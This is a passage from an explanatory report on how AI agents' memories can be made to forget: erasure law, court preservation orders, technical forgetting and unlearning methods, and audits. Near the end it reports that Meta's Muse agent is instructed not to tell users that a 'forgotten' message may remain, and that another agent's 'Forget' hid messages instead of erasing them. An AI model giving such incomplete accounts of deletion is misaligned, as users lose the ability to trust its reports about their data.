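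In a system of several agents, each agent may have its own memory, and they may also share one. Someone who deletes a sensitive file from a folder that an agent can read may be unable to check whether the information survives in any of these memories. They may not know which agent collected it, whether that agent passed it on, or which company to ask. Outdated facts can also spread from one memory to another, so accuracy is a problem as well as storage.

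CIANum and CNIL suggest giving each agent its own memory, with no automatic access to other agents' memories. They also suggest limiting the size of each memory and letting entries expire or be replaced by newer ones. Finally, they propose comparing memories to catch contradictions, and giving users a history of each task that lists the personal data, agents and outside services involved.

Some of these ideas conflict. Isolating memories stops a fact from spreading, but it also gives an operator more places to search for that fact, which is the problem raised in the note. A full history of each task helps a person trace their data, but it is also another store of personal data that needs its own retention period.

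More specific guidance may follow. TrustArc (2026) lists a second non-binding CNIL text on agents, from 5 August. The European board and the Commission have been writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the EU's AI Act. The French note expected these by the end of 2026 and urges the board to address agents directly after that.

Many organizations struggle with erasure even without agents. During 2025, 32 European regulators asked 7,943 organizations how they handle erasure requests, and 764 replied. Almost two thirds of the regulators rated compliance as average. Actual compliance may be worse, because some of the organizations that didn't reply may have feared an investigation.

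The EDPB found seven recurring problems: missing procedures, poor training, too little information for the public, misused exceptions, unclear retention periods, back-ups, and failed attempts to anonymize. One controller believed the right to erasure didn't cover personal data in emails. Another applied its longest retention period to everything. Some thought closing a user's account was the same as erasing the data. Others had masked part of a record and called the result anonymous.

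Half of the regulators raised concerns about back-ups. The board accepts that editing a back-up can be unwise, since its value depends on its being intact. In that case the controller should keep a list of the erasures it has granted and repeat them if it restores the back-up. This is essential for an agent, because restoring last month's store would also restore everything erased from it since then.

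Most of the organizations had not received any requests in two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Employees were among the groups less likely to make one. An agent that keeps notes on everyone it deals with could lead to more requests, and a company that has handled each one by hand would then have a lot of searching to do.

### Deletion rights in California

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) comes closest among the state laws. It covers larger businesses and those that trade heavily in data, and since 2023 it has protected their employees and job applicants as well as their customers. A business has 45 days to act on a deletion request and can extend this once by 45 more. It must pass the request on to its service providers. It can refuse for reasons including security, legal obligations, and internal uses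 the person would reasonably expect.

Loomba and Leong, two American privacy lawyers, explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026) that an assistant's memory is usually kept in searchable storage, so the law may treat it like any other customer database. They add that the CCPA counts inferences used to profile a person as personal information. If an assistant wrongly concludes that a user no longer has a gluten allergy, the user can have the error corrected. Deletion is less certain, because the statute grants it for information that a business collected from the consumer, and a business could argue that it produced the inference itself.

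California's legislature has addressed model weights more directly than Europe's. An amendment in force since January 2025 specifies that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, but does not specify how a business should delete that information from a trained model.

California's Delete Act of 2023 regulates data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a state website to send a single deletion request to every registered broker. From 1 August 2026, the Act requires brokers to check the list of requests at least every 45 days and delete what they hold on the people named there. The Act would cover a firm that built profiles from agents' memories and sold them, but it doesn't cover a company whose agent only remembers its own customers or staff.

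### Records an operator has to keep

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems (Article 19) and organizations that use them (Article 26) to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. These logs record events during operation, such as when the system ran and what it produced. High-risk uses include deciding who gets a job, a promotion or a loan, but not ordering valves.

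These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The rules will now apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Employment systems count as standalone.

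Both articles require six months' storage unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR requires erasure unless another law requires storage. Read literally, each law gives priority to the other. The sensible reading is probably that the operator must keep the log for six months but design it to hold as little information about people as possible, for instance by recording a case number instead of a conversation. The joint guidelines from the board and the Commission would be the obvious place to settle this.

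Older rules require financial firms to keep records for much longer. EU investment firms must store calls and electronic messages about client orders for five years, or up to seven if their regulator asks. American brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years. If an agent takes a client's order by chat, the chat falls under these rules, and the operator can't delete it after a month. The operator also can't use these rules to justify keeping everything else the client told the agent.

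Lawsuits, which a deletion schedule can't account for in advance, create another duty to keep data. A company in the United States that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop routinely deleting relevant material, a step known as a litigation hold. Under Rule 37(e) of the federal civil procedure rules, if electronic evidence is lost through carelessness, a court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavorable to the company, or even decide the case against the company. An agent whose notes expire after 30 days will keep destroying evidence until somebody switches the expiry off.

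### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles, alleging that the company's models reproduced them, both from training and from searches. To prove how often this happened, the newspaper needed to examine ChatGPT's output, some of which OpenAI was deleting every day. When a user deleted a chat, the company normally removed it from its systems within 30 days.

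The news organizations suspected that the deleted chats held the most useful evidence, because a reader who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might well delete the conversation afterwards. The surviving chats would then make copying look rarer than it was. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that she wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence.

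Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted with alarm that the order covered even temporary chats, which users had reason to think would vanish, and output served to paying business customers through OpenAI's programming interface. The order affected people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). At a hearing on 27 May, Wang made clear that the Enterprise version was exempt. The order also didn't affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their chats and so had nothing to preserve.

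OpenAI called the demand an overreach and asked Wang to reconsider. It then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in June. Instead of erasing the chats users deleted, the company moved them to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

The order also covered Europeans. OpenAI could not have refused their erasure requests by citing a legal obligation, because an American court order does not create one under EU or national law. It could have said it needed the chats to defend a legal claim, but that argument would have been strained for millions of people whose chats had nothing to do with newspapers.

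The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve data as of 26 September, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which Wang signed on 9 October. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to preserve future output for accounts linked to more than 80 named web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users were.

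In an update that month, OpenAI said it still held a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. The April date probably reflects the 30-day delay, since chats users deleted in mid-April would still have been on its systems when the order came. An American who deleted a conversation that summer could not make the deletion final. In November, Wang separately ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations 20 million older chats with identifying details removed.

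### One request, worked through

Suppose the manufacturer is in Ireland and starts using a newly released agent in January 2028 to plan shifts and score staff performance. That is a high-risk use, so the AI Act's duty to keep logs applies. On 4 September 2028 the company dismisses Nora, a machine operator, for repeated lateness. Her manager had relied on one of the agent's summaries. She brings an unfair dismissal claim on 2 October, and on 6 November she asks the company to erase everything the agent holds about her.

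The company has until 6 December to answer, or until 6 February 2029 if it can show that the request is complex and tells her so in time. It can't use the dispute as a reason to refuse the whole request. It has to go through the records and decide on each kind separately.

| Record | What the company does | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about a birthday collection and lunch breaks | Erases them, since it no longer needs them | Gone by 6 December 2028 |
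| Messages about the late shifts | Seals them for its lawyers under the exception for legal claims | Until the case is over |
| The summary her manager read | Seals one copy as evidence and removes the summary and its embedding from the agent's store | Until the case is over |
| The log of her performance score on 28 August | Keeps it under the AI Act and closes it to the agent | At least until 28 February 2029, and longer as evidence |
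| A lesson from 60 employees that late shifts followed by early ones cause lateness | Keeps it, if nobody could pick her out | No limit because of this request |
| Back-ups that the company overwrites every 30 days | Lists the erasures and repeats them if it restores a copy | Gone by 5 January 2029 |

If the tribunal rules on 12 March 2029, both sides have 42 days to appeal. If neither does, the case ends on 23 April and the company no longer needs the sealed messages for it. The company might want to keep them anyway, because Irish law allows six years to sue for breach of contract, and Nora could still claim an unpaid bonus. That would justify keeping her contract and pay records, but hardly every message about late shifts until 2034.

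In its reply, the company must tell Nora what it refused to erase and why, and that she can complain to the regulator or go to court. If the company sent the summary to an outside consultant, it must tell the consultant what it has erased. Parts of this answer could change depending on *Darashev*, a case about when an employee can have data removed from a personnel file. The EDPB listed the case as pending before the EU's highest court in February 2026.

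Erasing the messages may also hurt Nora, since one of them might show that her supervisor had approved a late start. Article 18 lets her ask the company to restrict the use of data she needs for a claim instead of erasing it, and she could first ask for a copy of everything. The company can't use her request as an excuse to destroy a message that would help her.

Sealing the records also keeps the agent from using them in later decisions. Irish tribunals can order an employer to take a dismissed worker back. If Nora wins her job back, an agent that could still read the summary would plan her shifts around the lateness she was dismissed for.

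## How can forgetting be built into an agent?

To comply with the law, Nora's employer must do more than delete rows from a database. Operators also want agents to forget so that the agents make better decisions or cost less to run. A method that works well for one of these purposes may do nothing for another.

### Decay and expiry dates

Decay can improve decisions by ranking records that the agent hasn't used lately below fresher ones. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe a formula for a record's weight:

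w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last used the record, η sets the pace of the decline, and κ sets its shape. After η days the weight is always 0.37. If κ is 1, the record loses the same share of its weight every day. A higher κ delays the drop and then makes it steeper, while a lower one makes the weight fall early and then linger. With η at 30 days, the weights are:

| Days since last use | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
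|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

Suppose κ is 1 and the software multiplies each record's similarity to the query by its weight. After 90 unused days, a close match with a similarity of 0.9 scores only 0.045, so a fresh record with a similarity of 0.3 ranks above it. But the old record may still come first if no other record mentions the supplier. Its full text also remains in the store, so decay does not satisfy an erasure request.

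The formula also depends on what counts as use. If each of the valve supplier's 17 quotes a year counts as a use of the note about the dispute, the note's weight never falls below 0.49. Decay by age would avoid this, but the supplier's tax number would then fade as quickly as the note.

Some systems also remove or archive a record once its weight falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, the agent would lose its record of a rare invoice fraud after three months without use. An operator can reduce this risk by setting a different decay rate for each type of record. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did so in *FSFM* for an assistant at China Mobile, with a rate of 0.05 for long-term business knowledge and 0.2 for passing context. If t is in days, these rates correspond to an η of 20 and 5 days respectively, which would be far too short for most of a purchasing agent's records.

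Expiry dates are simpler. The software labels each new record with a type and an expiry date, and a scheduled job deletes records that have passed it. This suits price quotes, which often state how long they are valid. However, the job doesn't delete summaries made from a quote, and the method fails when a record becomes outdated before its expiry date or is still needed after it.

An expiry date can also trigger a check instead of a deletion. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* (2026) describes a manager who tells an agent that a project is due on 15 December. The date in the company's project database later changes to 18 November. In Microsoft's design, the agent remembers how the manager likes reports laid out, but it looks up the due date in the database every time. An agent may not need to store a fact that it can look up in a reliable source.

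### Storing a record without using it

Outdated records can mislead an agent, yet they are often worth keeping. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, deal with this by separating what an agent stores from what it uses. Their system, RD-Forget, keeps every observation in an archive and builds a new extract for each question:

1. A language model reads the archive and picks out the facts that the question calls for.
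2. It files each fact under a slot made up of a subject, a relation and a scope, such as "supplier, dispute status, valves".
3. If two facts share a slot, the newer one replaces the older one in the extract.
4. If the question is about the past, the older fact becomes available again.
5. The software packs the chosen facts into at most 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, and the model answers from those.

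The slots keep an update from removing too much. Suppose Mira leaves her job at Acme for one at Beryl, and an older record places Beryl in Lyon. The system drops Acme from an answer about her current job but keeps the Lyon record, which it needs to work out which city she works in.

Li and Li switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 264 questions.

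| Version | Long conversations | Facts that changed | Chains of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 91.9 | 93.6 | 74.0 |
| Extract built without seeing the question | 77.9 | 82.1 | 56.0 |
| Outdated facts left in the extract | 68.6 | 60.3 | 51.0 |

Leaving outdated facts in the extract did the most damage, even though the archive had not changed. The exact scores may be unreliable because the same model built the extracts, answered the questions and graded two of the three tests.

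RD-Forget limits only the extract to 2,048 tokens, and the model must first read the stored history, so it doesn't save money. It also doesn't erase anything. It would leave the purchasing agent's ban in place, because the archive has no newer fact in the same slot.

### Following an update to the records that depend on it

Even if someone added the settlement letter to the store, the agent might still have conclusions it drew from the old dispute. TEPA's revocation rule withdraws records one at a time as evidence contradicts them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, also follow the links from a withdrawn record to anything that depends on it.

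Their system stores memories in a provenance graph, in which each link shows that one record supports another or that a decision used it. When new evidence arrives, a language model decides which old records it directly updates or contradicts. The software then works through the links and gives each dependent record a new state. With five records from the purchasing agent's store, the result would look like this:

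| Record | Link | State after the letter arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "We are in dispute with this supplier over 400 faulty valves." | Record 5 updates it | Superseded |
| 2. "Do not order from this supplier." | Record 1 supports it | Needs verification |
| 3. "Bought May's valves elsewhere at a higher price." | The decision used record 2 | Historical only |
| 4. "This supplier delivers within 12 days." | None | Active |
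| 5. "The dispute is settled and the supplier has repaired its production line." | New evidence | Active |

For questions about the present, the search raises the scores of active records, slightly raises those of records that need verification, and lowers the rest. Record 4 stays active, although a filter that withdrew everything similar to record 1 might have withdrawn it too. Record 2 doesn't disappear, because a settled dispute doesn't prove that the valves are now good.

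In a test with 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best rival. The whole gain came from questions that wrongly assumed an old fact was still true. Most of it seems to come from a separate step that checks the question for such assumptions, since accuracy fell to 83% without that step. When Wang and colleagues switched off the cascade through the links, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old records, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway.

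The researchers also supplied the links by hand, so the test didn't cover the hardest part of the job. A working agent would have to record the links itself whenever it writes something. PACMI keeps the original text of every record, which is useful for an audit but means it can't be used for erasure. By comparison, a system that rewrote its memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly.

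### What happens when the filter is wrong?

All these methods depend on judging which records are outdated. Vinayaka (*When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, 2026) measured what happens when that judgment is faulty. Each test question came with about ten memories, such as "I live in Boston" followed by "I moved to Austin". Vinayaka started with the correct label for each memory, then replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones.

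The table shows how GPT-4o-mini's accuracy changed compared with showing it every memory without labels, which gave 62.3%.

| Labels that were correct | Outdated memories dropped | All memories kept, with labels | Questions that lost a current fact they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +18.1 points | +15.7 points | 0% |
| 89% | +10.8 | +9.3 | 5% |
| 83% | +7.4 | +5.4 | 9% |
| 74% | +1.5 | −2.0 | 17% |
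| 61% | −9.8 | −11.8 | 26% |
| 55% | −12.3 | −11.8 | 28% |

Dropping memories raised accuracy by 18 points when every label was right, but lowered it by 12 points when nearly half the labels were wrong. Keeping every memory and only adding labels was no safer, because a wrong label misled the model even when the right fact was present.

Losing a current fact does more damage than keeping an outdated one. With Claude Haiku 4.5, filtering still gained 18.0 points when 20% of labels were wrong in the direction of keeping too much, but only 4.7 points when they were wrong in the direction of dropping too much. An operator can put this into a simple rule. If p is the probability that a record is outdated, H the harm of keeping an outdated record and L the loss from dropping a current one, it pays to drop the record only when

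p × H > (1 − p) × L

If L is four times H, the filter's confidence has to be above 80%. Archiving the record instead of destroying it reduces L, because someone can restore it.

Vinayaka's tests with random errors may overstate how well real filters work. A filter based on fixed rules labeled 81% of memories correctly but did not improve GPT-4o-mini's score. When a fact changed and then changed back, the filter mistook the final statement for a repeat of the first and ignored it. A filter combining rules with a language model labeled 90% of memories correctly and raised a larger Claude Sonnet model's score by 14.2 points. The questions were artificial, and a follow-up on a published benchmark was inconclusive, so the break-even points won't carry over to other agents. Vinayaka advises operators to test a filter on their own kind of data before letting it drop anything, and otherwise to keep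 every record without labels.

### Removing records to save space and time

A filter that saves money makes the same mistakes but brings less benefit. Disk space for text costs almost nothing, so most of any saving has to come from faster searches.

Gu and colleagues' system for China Mobile limits its store of records to 70% of its unrestricted size. It scores every record for the quality of its content, its business value, how recently and often the assistant has used it, and its risk. Dangerous material loses 10 points for risk and personal information loses 2. When the store is full, the system deletes the lowest-scoring 10% of records. In a test on 443,902 records from Guangdong province, the average search took 8.6 seconds instead of 11.1.

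What it kept is less impressive:

| Type of record | Share kept, Guangdong | Share kept, 31 provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Important business information | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Generic or navigation-only content | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| Personal information | 54.1% | 52.8% |
| Dangerous material added for the test | 0% | 0% |

Gu and colleagues present the loss of important records as a trade-off, but deleting 30% of the store at random would also have kept about 70% of those records and removed far more of the generic content. The scoring clearly worked for dangerous material but only partly for personal information, and a 46% chance of deletion isn't enough for a company that has to erase somebody's address.

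A gentler method did less harm and saved less. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, stored conversations as a graph of people, events and other items. Their design scores every item after each 400 turns of conversation:

score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × links + 0.20 × newness

An item's recency score halves every 90 days the agent doesn't use it, and its newness score halves every 1,000 turns. The software deletes items whose total score is below 0.10. If the agent created an item 2,000 turns ago and hasn't used it for a year, the item gets about 0.02 for recency and 0.05 for newness. If it also has no links, its total is about 0.07, and the software deletes it. An item with half the maximum score for links gets 0.10 from links alone, so the software never deletes it, however outdated it is.

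The forgetting rule, applied once to a graph of 27,021 items, removed 9.8% of them and reduced the file from 441 to 399 megabytes. The share of answers that a model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Saving 42 megabytes has almost no practical value. The graph itself reduced accuracy more than forgetting did. In a separate test, 45.4% of answers were correct with the graph, compared with 53.6% with a plain store of the original text.

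*FadeMem* (2026) reports a larger reduction in storage, 45%, along with better recall. But it also merges related records and resolves conflicts between them, so these results can't be attributed to decay alone. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns that heavy pruning can remove rare but essential knowledge. An operator can exempt such records from the size limit if someone has identified them in advance.

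### Erasing a record and its copies

Erasure has to reach every copy, and no ranking or size limit guarantees that. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted made-up codes in users' messages, let an agent summarize the conversations, and then deleted the codes from the original messages. When questioned, the agent revealed about 20% of the codes from its summaries, no fewer than when nothing had been deleted.

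The rate fell to zero when they also changed the summaries, whether by rewriting them from the cleaned messages, deleting the affected text, or replacing the code with a marker. But they searched only for exact codes, and such a search could miss a person's illness or address, which is easy to paraphrase.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets out the procedure in four steps: identify the derived copies, invalidate them, remove them, and rebuild the rest of the store from material the agent may still use. Invalidating the copies before removing them keeps the agent from using them during the later steps. Microsoft adds that deletions can fail, so the software should retry them, leave a marker in place of the record, and alert somebody if a copy survives. An agent that discards its lessons after each task, as in the Anti-Persistence design, has fewer copies to find.

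Some copies are in places an operator wouldn't think to look. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) examined mem0, a popular open-source memory system, and found that its delete function wrote the deleted memory's text into a separate history file. Deleted rows can also survive in the unused space of a database, and back-ups contain everything.

Destroying an encryption key gets around the search for copies. The operator stores records only in encrypted form and, instead of deleting a record, destroys the key that unlocks it. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable, including those in back-ups. A separate key for each record isn't enough, however, because the agent's summary of that record has its own key. Ameur and colleagues solve this by computing the key of each summary from the keys of its sources:

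key of a message = F(S, label of the message)

key of a summary = H(keys of all its sources, F(S, label of the summary))

S is a master secret, and F and H are one-way functions, meaning that nobody can work out the input from the output. Suppose a supplier's sales representative asks the manufacturer to erase an email that mentions his illness. Once nobody can compute the email's key, nobody can compute the key of a summary that drew on it or of a profile that drew on the summary, so the operator doesn't have to find either one.

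The remaining difficulty is destroying one key without losing the others, since they all come from S. The system arranges its secrets in a tree, where each secret generates the two below it. In a tree with eight keys at the bottom, numbered 000 to 111, S generates secrets 0 and 1, secret 0 generates 00 and 01, and so on. To destroy key 011, the system deletes S, 0, 01 and 011 and keeps 1, 00 and 010. From these it can still generate the other seven keys, but it can't work back up to 01, which generates 011. The real tree has 32 levels, so each erasure adds at most 32 small entries to the stored secret.

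Ten long conversations contained 71 planted secrets. An attacker who had every file and the current keys recovered 70 of them after ordinary deletion, 67 when each record had its own key, and none when the keys were linked.

The price is that the system erases a lot besides the secret. To be safe, it counts everything the model saw while writing a summary as a source, even if the model ignored most of it. When the researchers counted only the three closest matches as sources, the topics of 13 secrets leaked. If a summary has f source messages and the operator erases a random share p of all messages, the chance that the summary survives is about

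(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1% chance of being erased, a note written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while a summary based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the test, erasing 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the memories the agent wrote from whole sessions, but only 3.8% of those it wrote from four messages at a time.

When an agent forgets something, it can also lose information it should keep. A company can reduce this damage by having the agent write its notes from short excerpts and rebuild what it loses. When the agent wrote notes from whole sessions, forgetting lowered its score on questions it should still have been able to answer from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100, and rebuilding brought the score back to 27.9. When it wrote notes from four messages at a time, its score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7.

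An old copy of the master secret would undo key destruction, so the secret must stay out of ordinary back-ups. Key destruction also doesn't affect text that somebody copied out of the system earlier, another email that mentions the same illness, or anything in a model's weights. The encrypted text stays on the disk, so the method relies on nobody ever breaking the cipher.

### Removing data from a model's weights

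If the manufacturer had fine-tuned its model on staff emails, the surest way to make the model forget particular emails would be to retrain it without them. This is called exact unlearning, and for a large model it is usually too expensive to repeat for every request.

Partitioning the training data makes it cheaper. In a method named SISA, the operator divides the data into shards, trains a small model on each shard, and combines their predictions. One person's request then affects only the shard that contains that person's data. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) gives results for a model that predicts forest types:

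| Number of shards | Time to retrain one shard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.379 seconds | 71.99% |
| 50 | 0.160 seconds | 71.46% |
| 200 | 0.026 seconds | 70.60% |

Going from 5 shards to 200 made retraining about 130 times faster and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The speedup shrinks if deletion requests arrive together. For example, 50 random requests will affect about 32 of 50 shards, so the operator has to repeat nearly two thirds of the training.

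A language model is much harder to split up this way, because it learns from the whole body of text. *FlexOlmo* (2025) partly solves this by having each dataset owner train a separate module alongside a shared public model. The operator can later leave that module out. The manufacturer could drop everything its model had learned from the sales department's files, but it would have to retrain the module to remove what came from one salesperson's files.

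Even exact unlearning can expose the data it removes. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that uses differences between a model's outputs before and after retraining to infer what was removed. An operator who retrains a model should therefore also delete the old version, but can't delete copies or outputs that others have saved.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. One common technique trains the model to do worse on the unwanted text while another set of examples preserves its other abilities. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. For any set A of possible models, they ensure that

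Pr[unlearned model is in A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in A] + ζ

and that the same holds with the two models exchanged. If ε and ζ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and ζ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier than it would be after retraining.

Most methods for large models have no such guarantee, and research from 2025 and 2026 gives good reason to distrust them. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 works on keeping data out of models and ran their own experiments on images and text. They found that forgetting was often shallow, meaning that small changes to the weights could bring the knowledge back.

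Further training and compression, both of which can happen in ordinary use, may restore some of what a model was made to forget. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) cites seven studies in which modest further training restored supposedly forgotten knowledge, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed it without removing it. A newer method tested in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted this better than three common methods, but not as well as retraining. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 generally left more of the unwanted text in the model, so an operator who compresses a model to save money may partly reverse an earlier erasure.

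An attacker may be able to recover private information without changing the model. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered it from the scores that a model gives to possible next words. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, still lists guaranteed forgetting among the field's unsolved problems. For now, a company that expects erasure requests should keep personal data out of its training data and in a store it can edit.

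### A retention schedule for the purchasing agent

Suppose the manufacturer in Ireland combines these methods into rules for its purchasing agent. The periods are illustrative, except for the six years that Irish law allows for contract claims.

| Type of record | Trigger | Method | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price quotes | The quote's validity ends | Expiry | A quote that led to an order stays with the order |
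| Orders, inspections and payments | Six years after the order | Deletion with all derived copies | A lawsuit or a longer retention duty |
| Suppliers' bank details | Every payment | A fresh look-up in the accounting software, with no copy in memory | None |
| Disputes and bans | Every 90 days, or when the legal department closes a file | A check with the legal department, then revocation that follows the links | An open dispute keeps the ban in force until the next check |
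| Lessons | A source record changes, or a year passes without new evidence | A "needs verification" label, then a test | Safety warnings apply until somebody disproves them |
| Cases of fraud and serious defects | A review every five years | A searchable archive, exempt from decay and size limits | Names come out when nobody needs them |
| Personal details in emails | The company no longer needs them, or a valid request arrives | Key destruction and rebuilding of the affected summaries | Sealing, if a legal claim or retention duty requires the details |
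| Back-ups | 30 days | Overwriting | After a restoration, the company repeats every erasure on its list |

Under these rules, the ban on the valve supplier would have ended soon after the firms settled their dispute. Say the agent wrote its note on 14 April and the firms settled on 20 September. The check on 13 July would have shown that the dispute was still open. The next check, on 11 October, would have revealed the settlement letter, three weeks after the firms signed it.

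The agent would then have revoked the record of the dispute and marked the ban "needs verification". As a test, it could have ordered 20 valves and had them all inspected. If one valve in ten were still faulty, the inspection would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one. The case of the 400 faulty valves would have stayed in the archive, where a buyer could find it before placing a large order.

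The accounting software would still have rejected the test order, because the agent had also set the supplier's status there to "blocked". The graph needs a link from the ban to that entry, so that whoever lifts the ban also updates the entry.

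## How can an auditor tell whether an agent has forgotten?

The manufacturer's retention schedule only sets out what its software should delete. If the agent says it has no record of a deleted email, the email may be gone, or it may still be on the disk and the search missed it. An auditor therefore needs better evidence than the agent's own answers.

### What a delete button leaves behind

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. To remove one fact completely, a user may have to check the memory summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, the file library and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives time limits for some of these copies. The table combines the two pages.

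| What the user does | What may remain | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat, out of the user's sight | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons |
| Deletes a chat | Memories made from it and files saved to the library | Until the user deletes them |
| Deletes a saved memory | Mentions of the fact in past chats | Until the user deletes the chats |
| Deletes a saved memory | Logs of the deleted memory | Up to 30 days |
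| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | The original source of the information | Until the user deletes it |
| Deletes a library file in an Enterprise workspace | A copy in OpenAI's back-ups | Up to 30 additional days, or longer for security or legal reasons |

An auditor can easily mistake a missing file for an erased one. A company that requests a deleted library file through OpenAI's compliance interface may get the error "File not found in workspace" while a back-up still contains the file.

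Deleted information can also come back. When a ChatGPT user deletes the memory summary and turns memory off, the old chats stay in the history. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from those chats.

Meta told TIME that users can always tell its Muse agent to "forget" specific things. TIME found that this doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user shared the information. Muse's internal instructions tell it not to mention that the message may still be visible, and not to "frame that as something Muse failed to erase". Muse updates its notes on users every hour and analyzes the day's conversations every night, so it could copy the forgotten fact from a surviving message back into its notes. TIME doesn't report whether this happens.

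An investigation in the autumn found that a personal agent's "Forget" function hid messages from the user without erasing them, according to WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a December 2026 press release about work by the research institute Mila and Mozilla. The release doesn't name the agent. Users can see when a message remains in the chat, but they can't tell when the software has hidden a message instead of erasing it.

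### Following a deletion to the derived copies

These products lack what Ding and colleagues call deletion propagation. When an operator deletes a record, the deletion should also reach everything derived from it. This is one of five conditions they want a persistent agent to meet throughout its work. An agent that clears its memory after each task meets this condition automatically, because no derived copy survives the task.

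They also propose a way to test for it, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP-v0). It uses a list of events and snapshots of the agent's state to grade what happens to the agent's stored records, whereas most memory tests grade its answers. For the purchasing agent, the events might be an email arriving on Monday, the agent summarizing it on Tuesday, and the sender asking on Friday for it to be erased. A program would then check whether Saturday's snapshot still contained anything derived from the email. If it did, the agent would fail even if it had answered every question correctly.

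The protocol is only a pilot, and Ding and colleagues found that current memory software leaves out some of the fields the protocol needs. If a summary has no record of its sources, a checker can't tell that it came from the erased email. A snapshot also covers only the records the software includes, so data left in an omitted cache would not count against the agent.

### How the Forgetting Residue Score works

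The deletion test by Chen and colleagues, in which an agent went on revealing planted codes from its summaries, uses a measure called the Forgetting Residue Score (FRS). They divide the memory store into two tiers, raw messages and summaries. For each tier t, the score is

FRSₜ = planted codes recovered from tier t after deletion ÷ all planted codes

The result they report is the score of the worse tier. It is zero only if the questions recover nothing from either one.

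They ran the deletion test on 50 chat histories, after planting three codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in each. The table shows how the worse tier's score for the open model Gemma 3 12B varied with what the memory store kept.

| What the deletion did | Raw messages | Key facts | One-sentence summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as a control | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Removed the code from the raw text only | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
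| Cleaned the raw text and rewrote the affected summaries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Removed the code from every tier and dropped empty entries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Replaced the code with a marker in every tier | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o-mini gave similar results. But the zeros are less certain than they look. Chen and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.00 for them, which is too narrow for 50 histories. If a deletion method failed in 5% of histories, a test on 50 would still find no failures about 8% of the time.

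The score also covers only what an agent can put into words. When Chen and colleagues cleaned only the raw text, the score for raw messages was zero even though the old embeddings of that text remained. Someone with a copy of the database might be able to reconstruct part of the original text from those embeddings. Chen and colleagues leave tests of embeddings and caches to future work.

### An audit in six steps

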